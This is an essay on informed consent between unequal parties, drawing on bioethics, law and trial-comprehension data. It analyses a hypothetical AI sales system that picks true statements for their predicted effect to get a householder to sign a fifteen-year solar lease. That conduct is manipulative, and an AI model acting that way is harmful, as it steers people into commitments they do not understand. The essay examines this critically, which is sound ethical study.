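# Informed consent between unequal parties, and whether AI persuasion can manufacture it

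## What informed consent is and why unequal ability puts it in question

Informed consent is agreement that a competent person gives voluntarily and with adequate knowledge of what they are agreeing to. The doctrine became dominant in medicine during the twentieth century, replacing an older ethos of trusting the doctor to know best. People also consent to purchases, leases, loans and governments, often when the other side knows more than they do. The usual conditions for consent address that inequality fairly directly. They work much less well when both sides have the same facts but one reasons far better with them, or can predict how the other will react to each sentence. This second inequality has become a practical matter because AI systems now sell and campaign by conversation.

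### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. It can make a stranger's entry into a kitchen a visit rather than a trespass, and a surgeon's cut treatment rather than assault. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) described it as a power to remove a barrier to someone else's actions by an act of will, which may take only a nod. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes her best-known examples, including the battery that becomes a handshake and the theft that becomes a gift. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, say that people have rights, or claims, against interference with their bodies and property, and that to consent is to waive such a claim.

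Valid consent is agreement that makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. Informed consent is valid consent given with the knowledge the case requires, though people disagree about how much knowledge that is.

A signature is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two senses of informed consent. In the first, a person intentionally authorises a professional to go ahead, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. In the second, informed consent is compliance with an institution's rules. Either can occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp describe a nineteen-year-old who has long expected that her twin might need one of her kidneys. She authorises the operation after careful discussion, but the law does not recognise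 her consent because the legal age for it in her state is twenty-one. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent as long as a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient had not.

### The three usual conditions

Most accounts of informed consent require competence, information and voluntariness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats the term as shorthand for all three. Longer lists mostly split the information condition into what the other side discloses and what the person understands. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician facing a familiar procedure can give well-informed consent without any disclosure, which suggests that disclosure is only a means to understanding. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* also requires understanding in addition to competence and voluntariness.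 Other philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, even if the person fails to take it.

Consent is voluntary only if it is not coerced. On the usual philosophical definition, one person coerces another by threatening to make them much worse off if they refuse, compared with either their present position or the one they ought to be in. Bioethicists also worry about offers so attractive that the person stops weighing the risks. Milder influence is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who makes a prognosis sound better by putting the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end, and treats it as an open question how far this invalidates the patient's consent.

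These conditions apply more strictly in some settings than in others. In most commercial transactions, the law does not require a seller to disclose all relevant information or to check that the buyer has understood it. Faden and Beauchamp confined the term "informed consent" to medicine and research for a related reason, which is that contracts and leases almost always use a phrase like "express written consent". But they accepted that the concept could be extended to any substantially autonomous authorisation, and a lease is a natural case to apply it to.

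### Competence looks at one side only

Of the three conditions, competence is the one that concerns ability, but it is narrower than the problem of unequal ability. Competence is the ability to perform a task, in this case making a particular decision. Under the model that US clinicians widely accept, it depends on whether a patient can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for their own situation, and reason about the options.

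Bromwich and Millum illustrate the model with Medhi, an imagined man with moderate dementia and leukaemia. Medhi cannot understand that an early-stage drug trial is meant to study what the drug does to the body, and believes that it will cure him. Under the model, he cannot consent to the trial, which seems right. But the model would also stop him from giving blood, as he has done for years, because he cannot remember the difference between donating blood and donating plasma long enough to compare them. Bromwich and Millum find this result counterintuitive and propose splitting competence in two. Being able to value things would be enough to give a person the power to consent. If the person also had the more demanding capacity to be responsible for their decisions, others would not be permitted to overrule them for their own good. Roberts (2018) instead proposes that the level of ability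 a person must show should depend on how risky the decision is.

These proposals differ on which abilities count and how much of them a decision requires, but in all of them the test is whether the person consenting is able enough to make the decision, regardless of how able the other party is. Faden and Beauchamp describe competence as a continuum on which policy has to set a cut-off, with everyone above it treated as competent. In their example, a frightened young soldier who needs an operation is probably less able to make the decision than an experienced surgeon would be, but if both are above the cut-off, both may decide. A buyer who is above the cut-off likewise counts as competent whether the salesman is slow-witted or the best negotiator in the country.

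There is a good reason to keep the test this way. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes at length a chapter in which the philosopher Daniel Wikler observed that people of limited intellectual ability may not seem dull on a farm but may become so when they move to a city, where a brighter majority has arranged society to suit itself. Wikler concluded that people with artificially enhanced intellects would be within their rights to restrict the rights of everybody else. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) disagrees, arguing that classical liberalism permits restrictions on people who are incompetent but does not permit the enhanced to impose them on people of normal ability.

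Whoever is right about that, a comparative standard of competence has a drawback. If competence depended on how clever the other party was, the remedy for unequal ability would be to take the decision away from the weaker party. Losing the power to sign leases would do little to help a householder who is no match for a seller. So if unequal ability does spoil consent, the more promising explanations are those in which the weaker party is still competent and the fault lies elsewhere.

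Medical ethics does pay some attention to the practitioner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the need for robust consent tends to grow the more "conflicted and unsupervised" the practitioner is. But these conditions concern the practitioner's interests and oversight rather than ability, since a brilliant doctor and a mediocre one can be equally conflicted.

### Information gaps and reasoning gaps

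An information gap exists when one party knows relevant facts that the other does not. For example, someone selling a used car may know that the gearbox failed last winter when the buyer doesn't. The seller can close the gap by telling the buyer. Medicine also relies on disclosure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that it is usually required because of the "huge asymmetry in possession of knowledge" between clinicians and patients.

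A reasoning gap exists when one party can draw conclusions or predict the other's responses in ways the other can't match, even with the same facts. Two chess players can both see every piece, but the stronger player also sees where the position is heading and which reply the weaker player will probably make. Telling the weaker player more about the board would not make the match even. A capability gap is an information gap, a reasoning gap, or both.

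A reasoning gap is different from a failure to take information in, though the two are easy to confuse. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on the ethics of social robots, argues that having information does not by itself produce informed consent, because the person must also be able to internalise it. In clinical trials, for example, many participants who have had a plain explanation still fail to appreciate that the trial aims at general knowledge and not necessarily at their own medical good. This kind of failure concerns one person, and a better explanation might fix it. A reasoning gap is a relation between two people, or between a person and a machine, and it can remain even when the weaker party has understood everything they were told.

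Gaps in reasoning ability are also common. Patients agree to operations they could not plan, and clients accept advice from lawyers whose arguments they could not have constructed. Few people conclude that all such consent is void, possibly because institutions partly make up for the gap. For example, doctors owe duties to their patients, and a patient can ask for a second opinion.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate authority assume that those who govern and the people they govern have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. Central banks and constitutional courts strain this assumption without breaking it, because legislatures can still monitor them and revoke their powers. Under a superintelligent authority, several safeguards would weaken together, since each depends on the same human capacity for oversight. The argument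 is theoretical and its subject hypothetical, and a sales conversation is far smaller in scale than a government. Still, it gives a reason to ask whether a given safeguard on consent works only while the people doing the checking can keep up with the more capable party.

### A solar lease

In the following hypothetical case, the information gap is small but the reasoning gap is wide. A householder, an ordinary competent adult, opens a chat with an AI system that sells solar leases. Fourteen minutes later the householder signs a fifteen-year lease at $120 a month, rising 2.9% a year. Nothing the system wrote was false, and it disclosed the annual rise. It also chose each message for its predicted effect on the householder. The system is the persuader, the party that seeks agreement, and the householder is the listener, the party whose agreement it seeks.

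The householder has a total in mind: 180 payments of $120, or $21,600. The actual total is higher because each year's payments are 1.029 times those of the year before. The first year costs $1,440 and the second about $1,482. Over fifteen years the sum is

1,440 × (1.029¹⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.029 ≈ $26,600,

which is about $5,000, or 23%, more than the householder expects. By the final year the monthly payment has reached about $179.

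The householder had the starting payment, the rate and the term, so a calculator would have closed this part of the gap in ability. But the system can also estimate how this householder will react to a sentence about power cuts or rising electricity bills. A calculator would not have helped with that, and the householder has no comparable way to work out how the system is choosing its sentences.

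On a conventional reading, the consent is valid because the householder is competent, has heard about the rise, and has faced no threat. The only doubt is whether the consent was informed, since the householder agreed to a lease with rising payments while picturing the total for a flat one. The householder would still save money if the panels cut electricity bills by more than $26,600, but that would not show that the consent was valid, just as a successful operation does not show that the patient agreed to it.

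### Four views, and what would make the consent manufactured

Four views differ on what, if anything, is wrong with the signature. The understanding view holds that consent requires the weaker party to understand what they are agreeing to, so the missing $5,000 may count against their consent. The fair-dealing view holds that consent is valid unless the stronger party deals unfairly, for example by lying or making threats. On the manipulation view, the problem is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's reasoning, though its defenders disagree about exactly how to define manipulation. The gap view holds that a large enough difference in ability invalidates consent by itself, however honest the stronger party is.

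Manufactured consent is agreement that results from the persuader's choice of what to say rather than from the listener's understanding of the matter. The phrase is adapted from Walter Lippmann's "manufacture of consent" of 1922.

- The outcome depended on the selection of messages. Given a different set, equally accurate and equally relevant to the lease, the same householder would have declined the same terms.
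- The householder's grasp of the lease does not account for the decision to sign. If the householder would have walked away on seeing the correct total next to the likely savings, that is evidence for this condition. If the householder would have shrugged and signed anyway, the mistaken $21,600 made no difference, and the suspicion has to rest on something else.

Dependence on the messages is not enough without the second condition. A seller who mentions that the roof faces south may well change the householder's mind, but that fact is relevant to whether the panels will save money. This is rational persuasion, which changes someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can assess and reject. The hard cases combine rational persuasion with influence that meets the second condition. A seller might give eight accurate reasons to expect savings and mention the annual rise accurately but only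 once, when the householder is least likely to dwell on it.

As described, the solar lease case does not show whether either condition is met. The householder has the wrong total in mind, but we don't know whether they would have signed had they known the right one, or after a different conversation, and nobody can rerun the fourteen-minute conversation. An experimenter could come close by randomly assigning many householders to different sets of accurate messages about the same lease, comparing how many in each group sign, and then testing what each group understands. If signing rates differ and understanding does not, the selection of messages probably produced some of the signatures, though the results would not identify which ones. Those signatures might still be valid. On the fair-dealing view, for example, a householder could be bound by the lease even if the seller had manufactured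 their consent, provided that the seller had dealt fairly.

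## The view that consent requires the weaker party to understand

On the understanding view, whether the householder consented to the lease depends on what the householder understood when signing, even if the seller dealt fairly. The most developed version comes from medical ethics. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp derived it from a general theory of autonomous action.

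### Authorising and merely going along

Their theory requires intention, substantial understanding, substantial freedom from control and authorisation. That last requirement excludes much ordinary agreement. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* compares a patient who goes along with a doctor's orders to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. The child does not resist, but nobody would say that the child gave permission. Someone who authorises something uses their own right over it to give another person a right to act, and takes on some responsibility for the result.

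The person must understand both that they are giving permission and what they are permitting. A patient who mistakes the consent form for an insurance document has not authorised the operation, even if they could describe the operation accurately.

Neither kind of understanding has to be complete. In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress use nearly the same conditions and point out that people's actions are rarely, if ever, fully autonomous. On their account, an action is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of each is enough.

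Under this theory, consent also does not depend on how the parties arrived at the plan. Faden and Beauchamp reject the view, held by some writers on medical ethics, that informed consent is the same as shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient reason their way to a decision together. A patient can authorise a plan that the doctor devised alone, and can even authorise the doctor to make every later decision about treatment. So when the parties are unequal, the weaker party does not have to be capable of working out the plan.

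A signed form shows very little of this, though health professionals sometimes say "consenting the patient" to mean getting the signature. Faden and Beauchamp accept that institutions need rules about what counts as consent, but propose judging those rules by their results. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them on technicalities, and accepts fewer signatures from people who did not autonomously authorise anything. A hospital may also consider efficiency and what it can fairly ask of its staff, but whoever defends a departure from the ideal bears the burden of proof.

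### When influence becomes control

Faden and Beauchamp sort deliberate influence into coercion, manipulation and persuasion. Coercion requires a credible and severe threat that the target cannot resist, while persuasion works through reasons. Manipulation includes the wide range of influence between them, such as rearranging someone's options, slanting the facts or playing on guilt. On their account, coercion always takes control of a decision from the person, persuasion never does, and manipulation sometimes does. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, calls this the predominant classification in bioethics and says the standard moral verdicts follow it, with rational persuasion always permissible and coercion almost never permissible.

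In this scheme, circumstances cannot coerce anyone. A patient with cancer may have no hope of survival without a disfiguring operation, but the disease does not count as a controlling influence because it has no purposes. Bloche (1996) argues in *Beyond Autonomy* that this restriction is strategic, since without it many seriously ill patients could not consent to anything. The restriction is a little awkward to apply to an AI seller, because people may disagree about whether the software intends anything, though the company that uses it to sell leases certainly does.

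Manipulation is the difficult category. Faden and Beauchamp think it undermines autonomy when the target cannot resist it reasonably easily, or when it interferes with substantial understanding. Bloche objects that nobody can simply observe whether a person who gave in could have resisted. Answering that counterfactual question requires some view of how much pressure people ought to withstand. Blumenthal-Barby objects instead that the resistibility test overlooks influence that people never notice, where the problem is not that the influence was too strong.

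Persuasion seemed safe because patients can weigh a doctor's reason for surgery and reject it, and they usually understand the choice better for having heard it. American informed-consent law therefore lets doctors recommend treatments as well as describe them.

Some people in medicine have been less confident about persuasion between unequals. Since the early 1970s, genetic counsellors have generally avoided giving opinions on whether a client should have children. In the 1980s, when medical authorities were recommending that doctors advise women with HIV against pregnancy, some critics argued that the imbalance between counsellor and patient made any persuasion coercive. Bloche discusses the case of a woman known as Carol Doe, who sued two New York hospitals after having an abortion in 1988. She alleged that an obstetrician had told her that it would be wrong not to have one, and that she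 could no longer receive prenatal care at his hospital's clinic. On the conventional account, withdrawing care is the more serious of the two because it may amount to a threat, while accurate information followed by a respectful recommendation would not have undermined her consent.

A very able persuader poses a problem for the conventional account. Suppose the solar seller has forty true and relevant statements and can predict which eight, in which order, will get this householder to sign. The householder can assess each of the eight but not the seller's choice of those eight from the forty, and that choice may decide whether the householder signs.

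Faden and Beauchamp could reply that slanting true information is manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby's list of what they count as manipulation includes presenting information so that people draw predictable inferences. The issue would then be whether the householder could easily have resisted. A high rate of signing would not show that they couldn't, because a doctor who explains that an appendix is about to burst also persuades nearly everyone. So when the persuader is truthful, the scale of influences gives limited guidance by itself, and judging the consent depends largely on whether the listener understood.

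### How disclosure came to stand in for understanding

Courts have found understanding hard to assess, since a judge can usually establish what a doctor said more easily than what a patient understood. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* describes the legal doctrine of informed consent as primarily a law of disclosure.

In Britain, the medical profession long set the standard for how much doctors had to tell patients. Under the English case Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported the doctor's actions. In Sidaway v Board of Governors of the Bethlem Royal Hospital (1985), the House of Lords rejected a claim by a woman who developed paraplegia after an operation on her spine. Her surgeon had not mentioned this risk, which was below 1%.

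In Canterbury v. Spence (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had already ruled differently. A surgeon had operated on a nineteen-year-old with back pain without telling him of a roughly 1% risk of paralysis, and the patient later became paralysed. The court held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant when deciding about the treatment. Faden and Beauchamp place the case at the start of the period in which informed consent flourished. By 2016, nearly half of US states judged disclosure from the patient's point of view.

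The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar standard in Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and mothers with diabetes have a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal delivery. She was not told of this risk, partly because the obstetrician worried that women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did stick, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

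The material-risk standard helps the weaker party considerably, because patients' concerns now determine what a doctor has to mention. Montgomery also comes fairly close to requiring understanding. The doctor must take reasonable care to ensure that the patient is aware of the material risks, and bombarding the patient with technical detail does not meet this duty. But a doctor can meet it and still leave the patient confused.

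Under the North Carolina statute that accepts a signed form from a patient who did not understand it, consent may also be valid even if the doctor disclosed nothing, provided that a reasonable person would have agreed after a proper disclosure. Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught law at Yale, thought that the courts had imposed little more than a duty to warn and had turned informed consent into a "cruel hoax". Faden and Beauchamp partly sympathise with him but point out that consent can be legally effective even when it falls far short of autonomous authorisation.

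### What patients and trial participants understand

Clinical trials are a good place to check whether people understand what they consent to, because written informed consent is the accepted international standard and researchers have often asked participants afterwards what they understood. In *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) pooled 103 such studies, covering 135 groups of participants, and excluded studies of patients with cognitive deficits.

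| What participants had to understand | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Participation was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| The risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
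| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Alternative treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| The treatment might not succeed | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

The top rows are arguably more worrying than the bottom ones. Nearly half of participants did not grasp that chance would decide their treatment, which is not surprising because randomisation is an unfamiliar idea. But about a quarter did not understand that they were in a study, and about a quarter did not understand that taking part was voluntary. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, someone who does not realise they may refuse has hardly authorised anything, and is closer to the child in the principal's office.

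The figures are imprecise. Results varied widely between studies, and some interviews took place long after the event (about five years after the trial in the largest study), so they partly measured memory. But many studies used closed questions, which let people pick the right answer from a list. Participants did worse on several components when they had to answer in their own words, and fewer could name a risk than appeared to understand the risks. *The reality of informed consent*, a newer review (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also describes patients' comprehension of the basic components as limited.

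Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in any component of understanding over thirty years. They suggest that understanding may have reached its ceiling, that trials may have become more complicated, that investigators may not have tried hard enough, or that their analysis lacked the statistical power to detect a change. If understanding has reached its ceiling, the understanding view sets a standard that medicine cannot meet for a large minority of participants, but if investigators have not tried hard enough, the standard is demanding but fair. Some evidence supports the latter explanation. Another meta-analysis, which Tam and colleagues cite, found that better consent forms and longer discussions significantly increased understanding, though multimedia presentations did not.

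### Whether the view rules out too much

Applied strictly, the view would invalidate the consent of a large share of the people in these trials. It would also threaten much everyday consent, since people routinely accept contract terms they have not read. Blumenthal-Barby objects that if autonomy requires substantial understanding, no decision based on inadequate information is autonomous. She borrows an example from the philosopher James Stacey Taylor about the explorer Martin Frobisher, who made voyages to collect gold and brought back fool's gold. Frobisher was clearly acting autonomously even though he did not understand what he was carrying.

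The example illustrates autonomy better than it illustrates consent. Frobisher was directing his own expedition, and his mistake about the ore did not give anyone else permission to do anything. An investor who paid for the voyage believing the ore was gold would be a closer parallel to the householder. It is much less obvious that such an investor agreed to fund shipping worthless rock.

The objection becomes harder to answer as the capability gap grows, because more capable parties can offer more complicated deals. A cleverer seller does not automatically raise the standard, since the listener has to understand the lease, and the lease is the same whoever sells it. But an AI system might design a lease whose payments tracked electricity prices, weather and the household's habits, and that saved most households money. On this view, a householder who could not follow its terms could not validly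 sign it, however good the bargain. As the gap widened, weaker parties would be unable to validly accept a growing number of offers, including good ones.

A strict rule would exclude people with less education and people in low-income countries more often than others. In the trials that Tam and colleagues reviewed, people with less education were less likely to understand randomisation, placebo or their freedom to withdraw, and people in low-income countries were less likely to understand that participation was voluntary. A comparative standard of competence has the same drawback.

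Some philosophers conclude that consent needs very little understanding. Defenders of an understanding requirement usually reply that the amount needed depends on the decision. Beauchamp and Childress say that the line between adequate and inadequate understanding should reflect what the person is deciding, and mention surgery, choosing a university and hiring an employee. The natural way to develop this is to let the requirement rise with the stakes, as Roberts proposes for competence. Someone agreeing to surgery would then need to know much more than someone buying a coffee, who needs to know that it is coffee and roughly what it costs.

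This reply deals with the coffee but helps less with surgery, where the stakes are high and the gap is often wide too. In an earlier edition of their textbook, which Bloche quotes, Beauchamp and Childress say that patients need not be better informed than people making a financial investment or hiring an employee. They make the comparison to stop medical ethics from demanding too much of patients. But it also implies that people making investments ought to understand them reasonably well, so someone selling a fifteen-year lease can't easily use it to excuse a buyer's poor understanding.

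Delegation is another possible solution. Beauchamp and Childress consider a patient who signs a consent form without reading it. The patient has not autonomously authorised the procedure, because they lack material information about it, but depending on the context they may have autonomously authorised the doctor to proceed. In that case, they need to understand whom they are trusting and with what. This makes sense when the stronger party has a duty to act in the weaker party's interests. A solar seller ordinarily has no such duty, and a householder who left the decision to the seller would be trusting a party that wants them to sign.

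The reply about stakes avoids the view's most absurd consequences, but it makes the view somewhat vague. We can't use the view to judge whether consent is valid until we decide how much understanding a particular decision requires. Beauchamp and Childress acknowledge that this threshold may look arbitrary, and think it best to set it in context.

### The verdict on the solar lease

The householder plainly meant to authorise something. They knew they were signing a lease and were free to refuse, but they thought the total was $21,600 when it was about $26,600.

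Whether this mistake invalidates the consent depends on whether the total is material and how accurately a householder has to know it. The material-risk standard is a reasonable guide to materiality, although the courts developed it for medicine. A reasonable person in the householder's position would probably attach significance to an extra $5,000, since saving money is a common reason for leasing panels. The total can be material even to someone who would have signed anyway.

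A householder making a fifteen-year commitment needs a fairly good grasp of what it costs, though not the exact total. An estimate of around $25,000 would have been close enough, but this householder's estimate left out the annual rise. On the understanding view, the consent is therefore probably invalid, because it was not informed. Under disclosure rules alone, it would probably be valid, because the seller had stated every figure needed to calculate the total.

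The seller could easily remedy this by showing the householder the total and asking them to explain in their own words what they would pay over the fifteen years. If the householder got it right, understood the other important terms and still signed, a supporter of the understanding view would have little left to object to, even if the seller still chose every sentence for its predicted effect.

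## The view that consent stands unless the stronger party deals unfairly

A solar company can check what its system told a householder, but it cannot directly check what the householder understood. Under the fair-dealing view, it does not have to, because the householder is responsible for any mistake that the seller did nothing to cause.

The view also fits how people react when they learn that consent was poorly informed. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, note that clinical research has continued much as before despite evidence that participants misunderstand it. They describe a study in which Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts what people must understand before joining research with a biobank, which stores biological samples. After agreeing on a list, the panel learned that a third of potential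 participants did not understand everything on it, even after reviewing the information and retaking the test. For several items, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them, and many could not reconcile this reluctance with their own views on consent. They may have been lenient because biobank research carries little risk, but some suspected that what researchers ought to disclose differs from what participants ought to understand.

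### Consent as a waiver

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill developed much of the basis for the view in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They treat informed consent as a waiver, which permits one particular act that would otherwise breach the patient's bodily integrity, liberty or privacy. Faden and Beauchamp, by contrast, start from autonomous action. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* quotes Manson and O'Neill as denying that consent is primarily "a way of exercising individual autonomy".

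People waive rights by communicating, and Manson and O'Neill set standards for that communication. The doctor's statements must be intelligible to the patient, relevant to the decision, accurate, and possible for the patient to assess. A solar seller who met the same standards would describe the payments in ordinary language, leave out irrelevant details, get the figures right, and give the householder some way to check them.

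Most of this concerns the speaker, but intelligibility also depends on the listener. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, reads Manson and O'Neill as also requiring the patient to understand whatever the doctor must disclose, because communication fails if the patient doesn't understand. On their account, then, the test is whether the two parties communicated, which depends on both the persuader's conduct and the listener's understanding.

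### Fair transactions

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer went further in 2010. On their fair-transaction model, someone who asks for consent may go ahead if they have treated the other person fairly and responded reasonably to what looked like agreement. In one of their examples, a man asks to borrow a lawn blower. The owner thinks he said "lawn mower" and agrees, although she would not have lent him the blower. Miller and Wertheimer think he may take the blower, and they are not much interested in whether her agreement counts as consent.

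*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) uses the model to argue against the theory of autonomous authorisation. Two of its objections concern the party that asks for consent. One is that investigators need fair notice of when they can rely on a participant's consent, and the other is that their responsibility for what the participant understands has reasonable limits. An investigator who explained a study well and answered every question should not discover a year later that the consent was void because of a misunderstanding that nobody could have noticed. Contract law also generally takes an "objective" approach to what the parties intended, going by what their words and conduct conveyed rather than by their private thoughts. Randy Barnett explains this approach through his theory that contracts are based on consent.

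Millum and Bromwich reply that validity still matters when people can undo what has happened. Suppose the man had asked to keep the blower. He would have done nothing wrong by taking it home, but the owner would have reason to ask for it back because her consent was invalid. Surgeons cannot undo an operation, but a company can cancel most of a fifteen-year lease. If a householder misheard "fifteen years" as "five years", the company might be blameless for installing the panels, but the householder would still have a good case for ending the lease.

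### How little a person needs to understand

Millum and Bromwich think consent depends partly on what the listener understands, but the listener needs to understand only three things: that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to permit. Without this understanding, there is no consent to assess. A patient who says yes thinking the doctor asked about traffic on the highway has not agreed to a blood test. But people can agree to something without knowing its risks or purpose, as when someone lends a friend a car for an hour without asking why.

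It can be hard to tell what someone is permitting. Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient who agrees to a needle in his arm while picturing an ordinary hypodermic. The doctor is about to use a much wider needle, which the patient would have refused. They think his consent is valid if he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, but not if he took it to mean a hypodermic and the doctor meant the wide one, because then the two never agreed on the same change to his rights.

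In their main argument, Millum and Bromwich compare two versions of a drug trial. The drug has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first version, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both and says that there may be others. In the second, she also knows about C but says exactly the same thing. The participant understands the same facts in both versions, yet the consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the researcher's silence about C invalidates the consent.

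They therefore treat disclosure as a separate requirement. The researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. If she withholds such a fact and it would have changed the decision, she has taken control of the participant's choice, even if she only wanted to spare the participant worry.

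Under this account, someone can give valid consent to a very bad idea. Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of an experimental brain implant. He may understand little more than that surgeons will open his skull and put something in it. They think his consent could be valid but that enrolling him may still be wrong, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well. That duty becomes stricter as the stakes rise. This makes the minimal standard easier to accept in medicine than in sales, where the householder would have little protection beyond the test for validity.

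The argument also proves less than Millum and Bromwich need. The two versions of the trial show that understanding is not the only thing that matters, but not that people can validly consent without understanding the serious known risks. Someone could require both honest disclosure and an understanding of those risks, as Dougherty does.

### Dougherty on deception and disclosure

Dougherty's best-known argument, in "Sex, Lies, and Consent" (2013), opposes the idea that it is only a minor wrong to deceive someone into sex about such things as one's hair colour, occupation or romantic intentions. *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) sets out the argument before criticising it. Dougherty held that some lies invalidate consent, namely those that concern the sexual encounter and hide a deal breaker, meaning something that would have led the other person to refuse. Since sex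 without valid consent is seriously wrong, he concluded that deceiving someone into it is seriously wrong however trivial the subject of the lie.

Dougherty explained this by saying that we waive only the rights we intend to waive. In one of his examples, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent is invalid, but excuses Candace because her ignorance is justifiable. Bromwich and Millum object that near strangers would then have to spend an hour or so going through possible deal breakers before having sex. They agree with Dougherty about lies, but they explain the wrong as a kind of control, in which a liar uses what they know to steer another person's decision. On their view, Courtney's consent stands because Candace knew no more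 about the skis than Courtney did and so did not control her decision.

Manson replied to Dougherty that a lie undermines consent only if it hides a strong deal breaker. Bromwich and Millum disagree, arguing that a lie that changes someone's decision controls it, even if the person barely cared about the subject of the lie. On their account, a solar seller who lied about where the panels were made would lose the lease if this mattered to the householder and the seller had reason to think so. They say contract law is similarly strict about minor fraud.

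In 2020, Dougherty turned from lies to failures to help people decide. He argues that someone who asks for consent has duties to put the other person in a good position to decide, and cannot rely on an agreement that results from breaching those duties. A physician who does not mention that removing the prostate causes sterility cannot appeal to the signature of a patient who would have refused had he known. Dougherty thinks this account explains more than one based on control, because it also covers laziness. A researcher who hands out no information sheets because nobody reads them is not controlling anyone, but has still breached a duty to the participants.

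These duties require only what one can reasonably expect of the person who has them. Dougherty imagines a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knows that the radiation is dangerous, and another who does so in 2000 without mentioning the danger. Only the second patient can complain that the researcher failed to disclose it.

But Dougherty does not think that good conduct is enough. In another of his cases, a refugee is trapped in a shelled building, and a medic who does not share the refugee's language can only use gestures to offer to pull them out. Doing so now carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could safely free the refugee later, but there is a 10% chance that the building will collapse first. The refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has done everything possible, but Dougherty argues that the consent is invalid because the refugee does not know about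 the risk or the alternatives. The medic has to act in the refugee's best interests instead.

This seems right, and it is a serious problem for a pure conduct view. Someone who thinks fair treatment is enough could reply that the medic may still go ahead, but then the emergency permits the rescue, and a solar seller cannot appeal to an emergency. If the refugee had given the same thumbs-up to a fifteen-year lease, nobody would think the refugee owed the payments.

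### Deals that the weaker party wants

Dougherty adds that if the standard were too high, people would miss out on valuable dealings with each other. Miller and Wertheimer use this point against the understanding view. They argue that it is disrespectful to void the consent of willing research participants because they understand the study poorly, and that doing so can keep people out of research that may benefit them or is at least unlikely to harm them. In *From the Director: Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, the director of PRIMR, a research-ethics organisation, calls their article brilliant but is not sure it is right.

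The same argument applies to markets. If courts voided leases whenever the customer had misjudged the total, companies would have a reason to avoid customers who were bad at arithmetic, including those who wanted the panels.

But the argument is weaker for leases than for trials. An ethics committee has usually reviewed a trial before anyone asks a patient to join it. Gopal Sreenivasan, whom Millum and Bromwich cite, relies on independent review when he argues that participants may need to understand very little if a trial's risks and direct benefits compare favourably. Nobody has reviewed the lease for the householder. The law can also let the weaker party choose whether to cancel, so a household that likes its lease can keep it. Companies would pass on some of the cost of cancellations, so weaker parties might still pay more or get fewer offers, but they would not be barred from the deal.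 A householder who would have refused the lease at $26,600 does not lose a deal they wanted when it is cancelled.

### True but selective speech

Anyone who judges consent by the persuader's conduct has to explain when a persuader who says only true things is dealing unfairly. Millum and Bromwich argue that a persuader deceives by staying silent when the listener would naturally draw a false conclusion from the silence. For example, up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture get a spinal headache afterwards. Patients expect a clinician to mention risks that are common and not trivial, so if the clinician lists other risks but omits the headache, they will naturally conclude that it isn't a risk.

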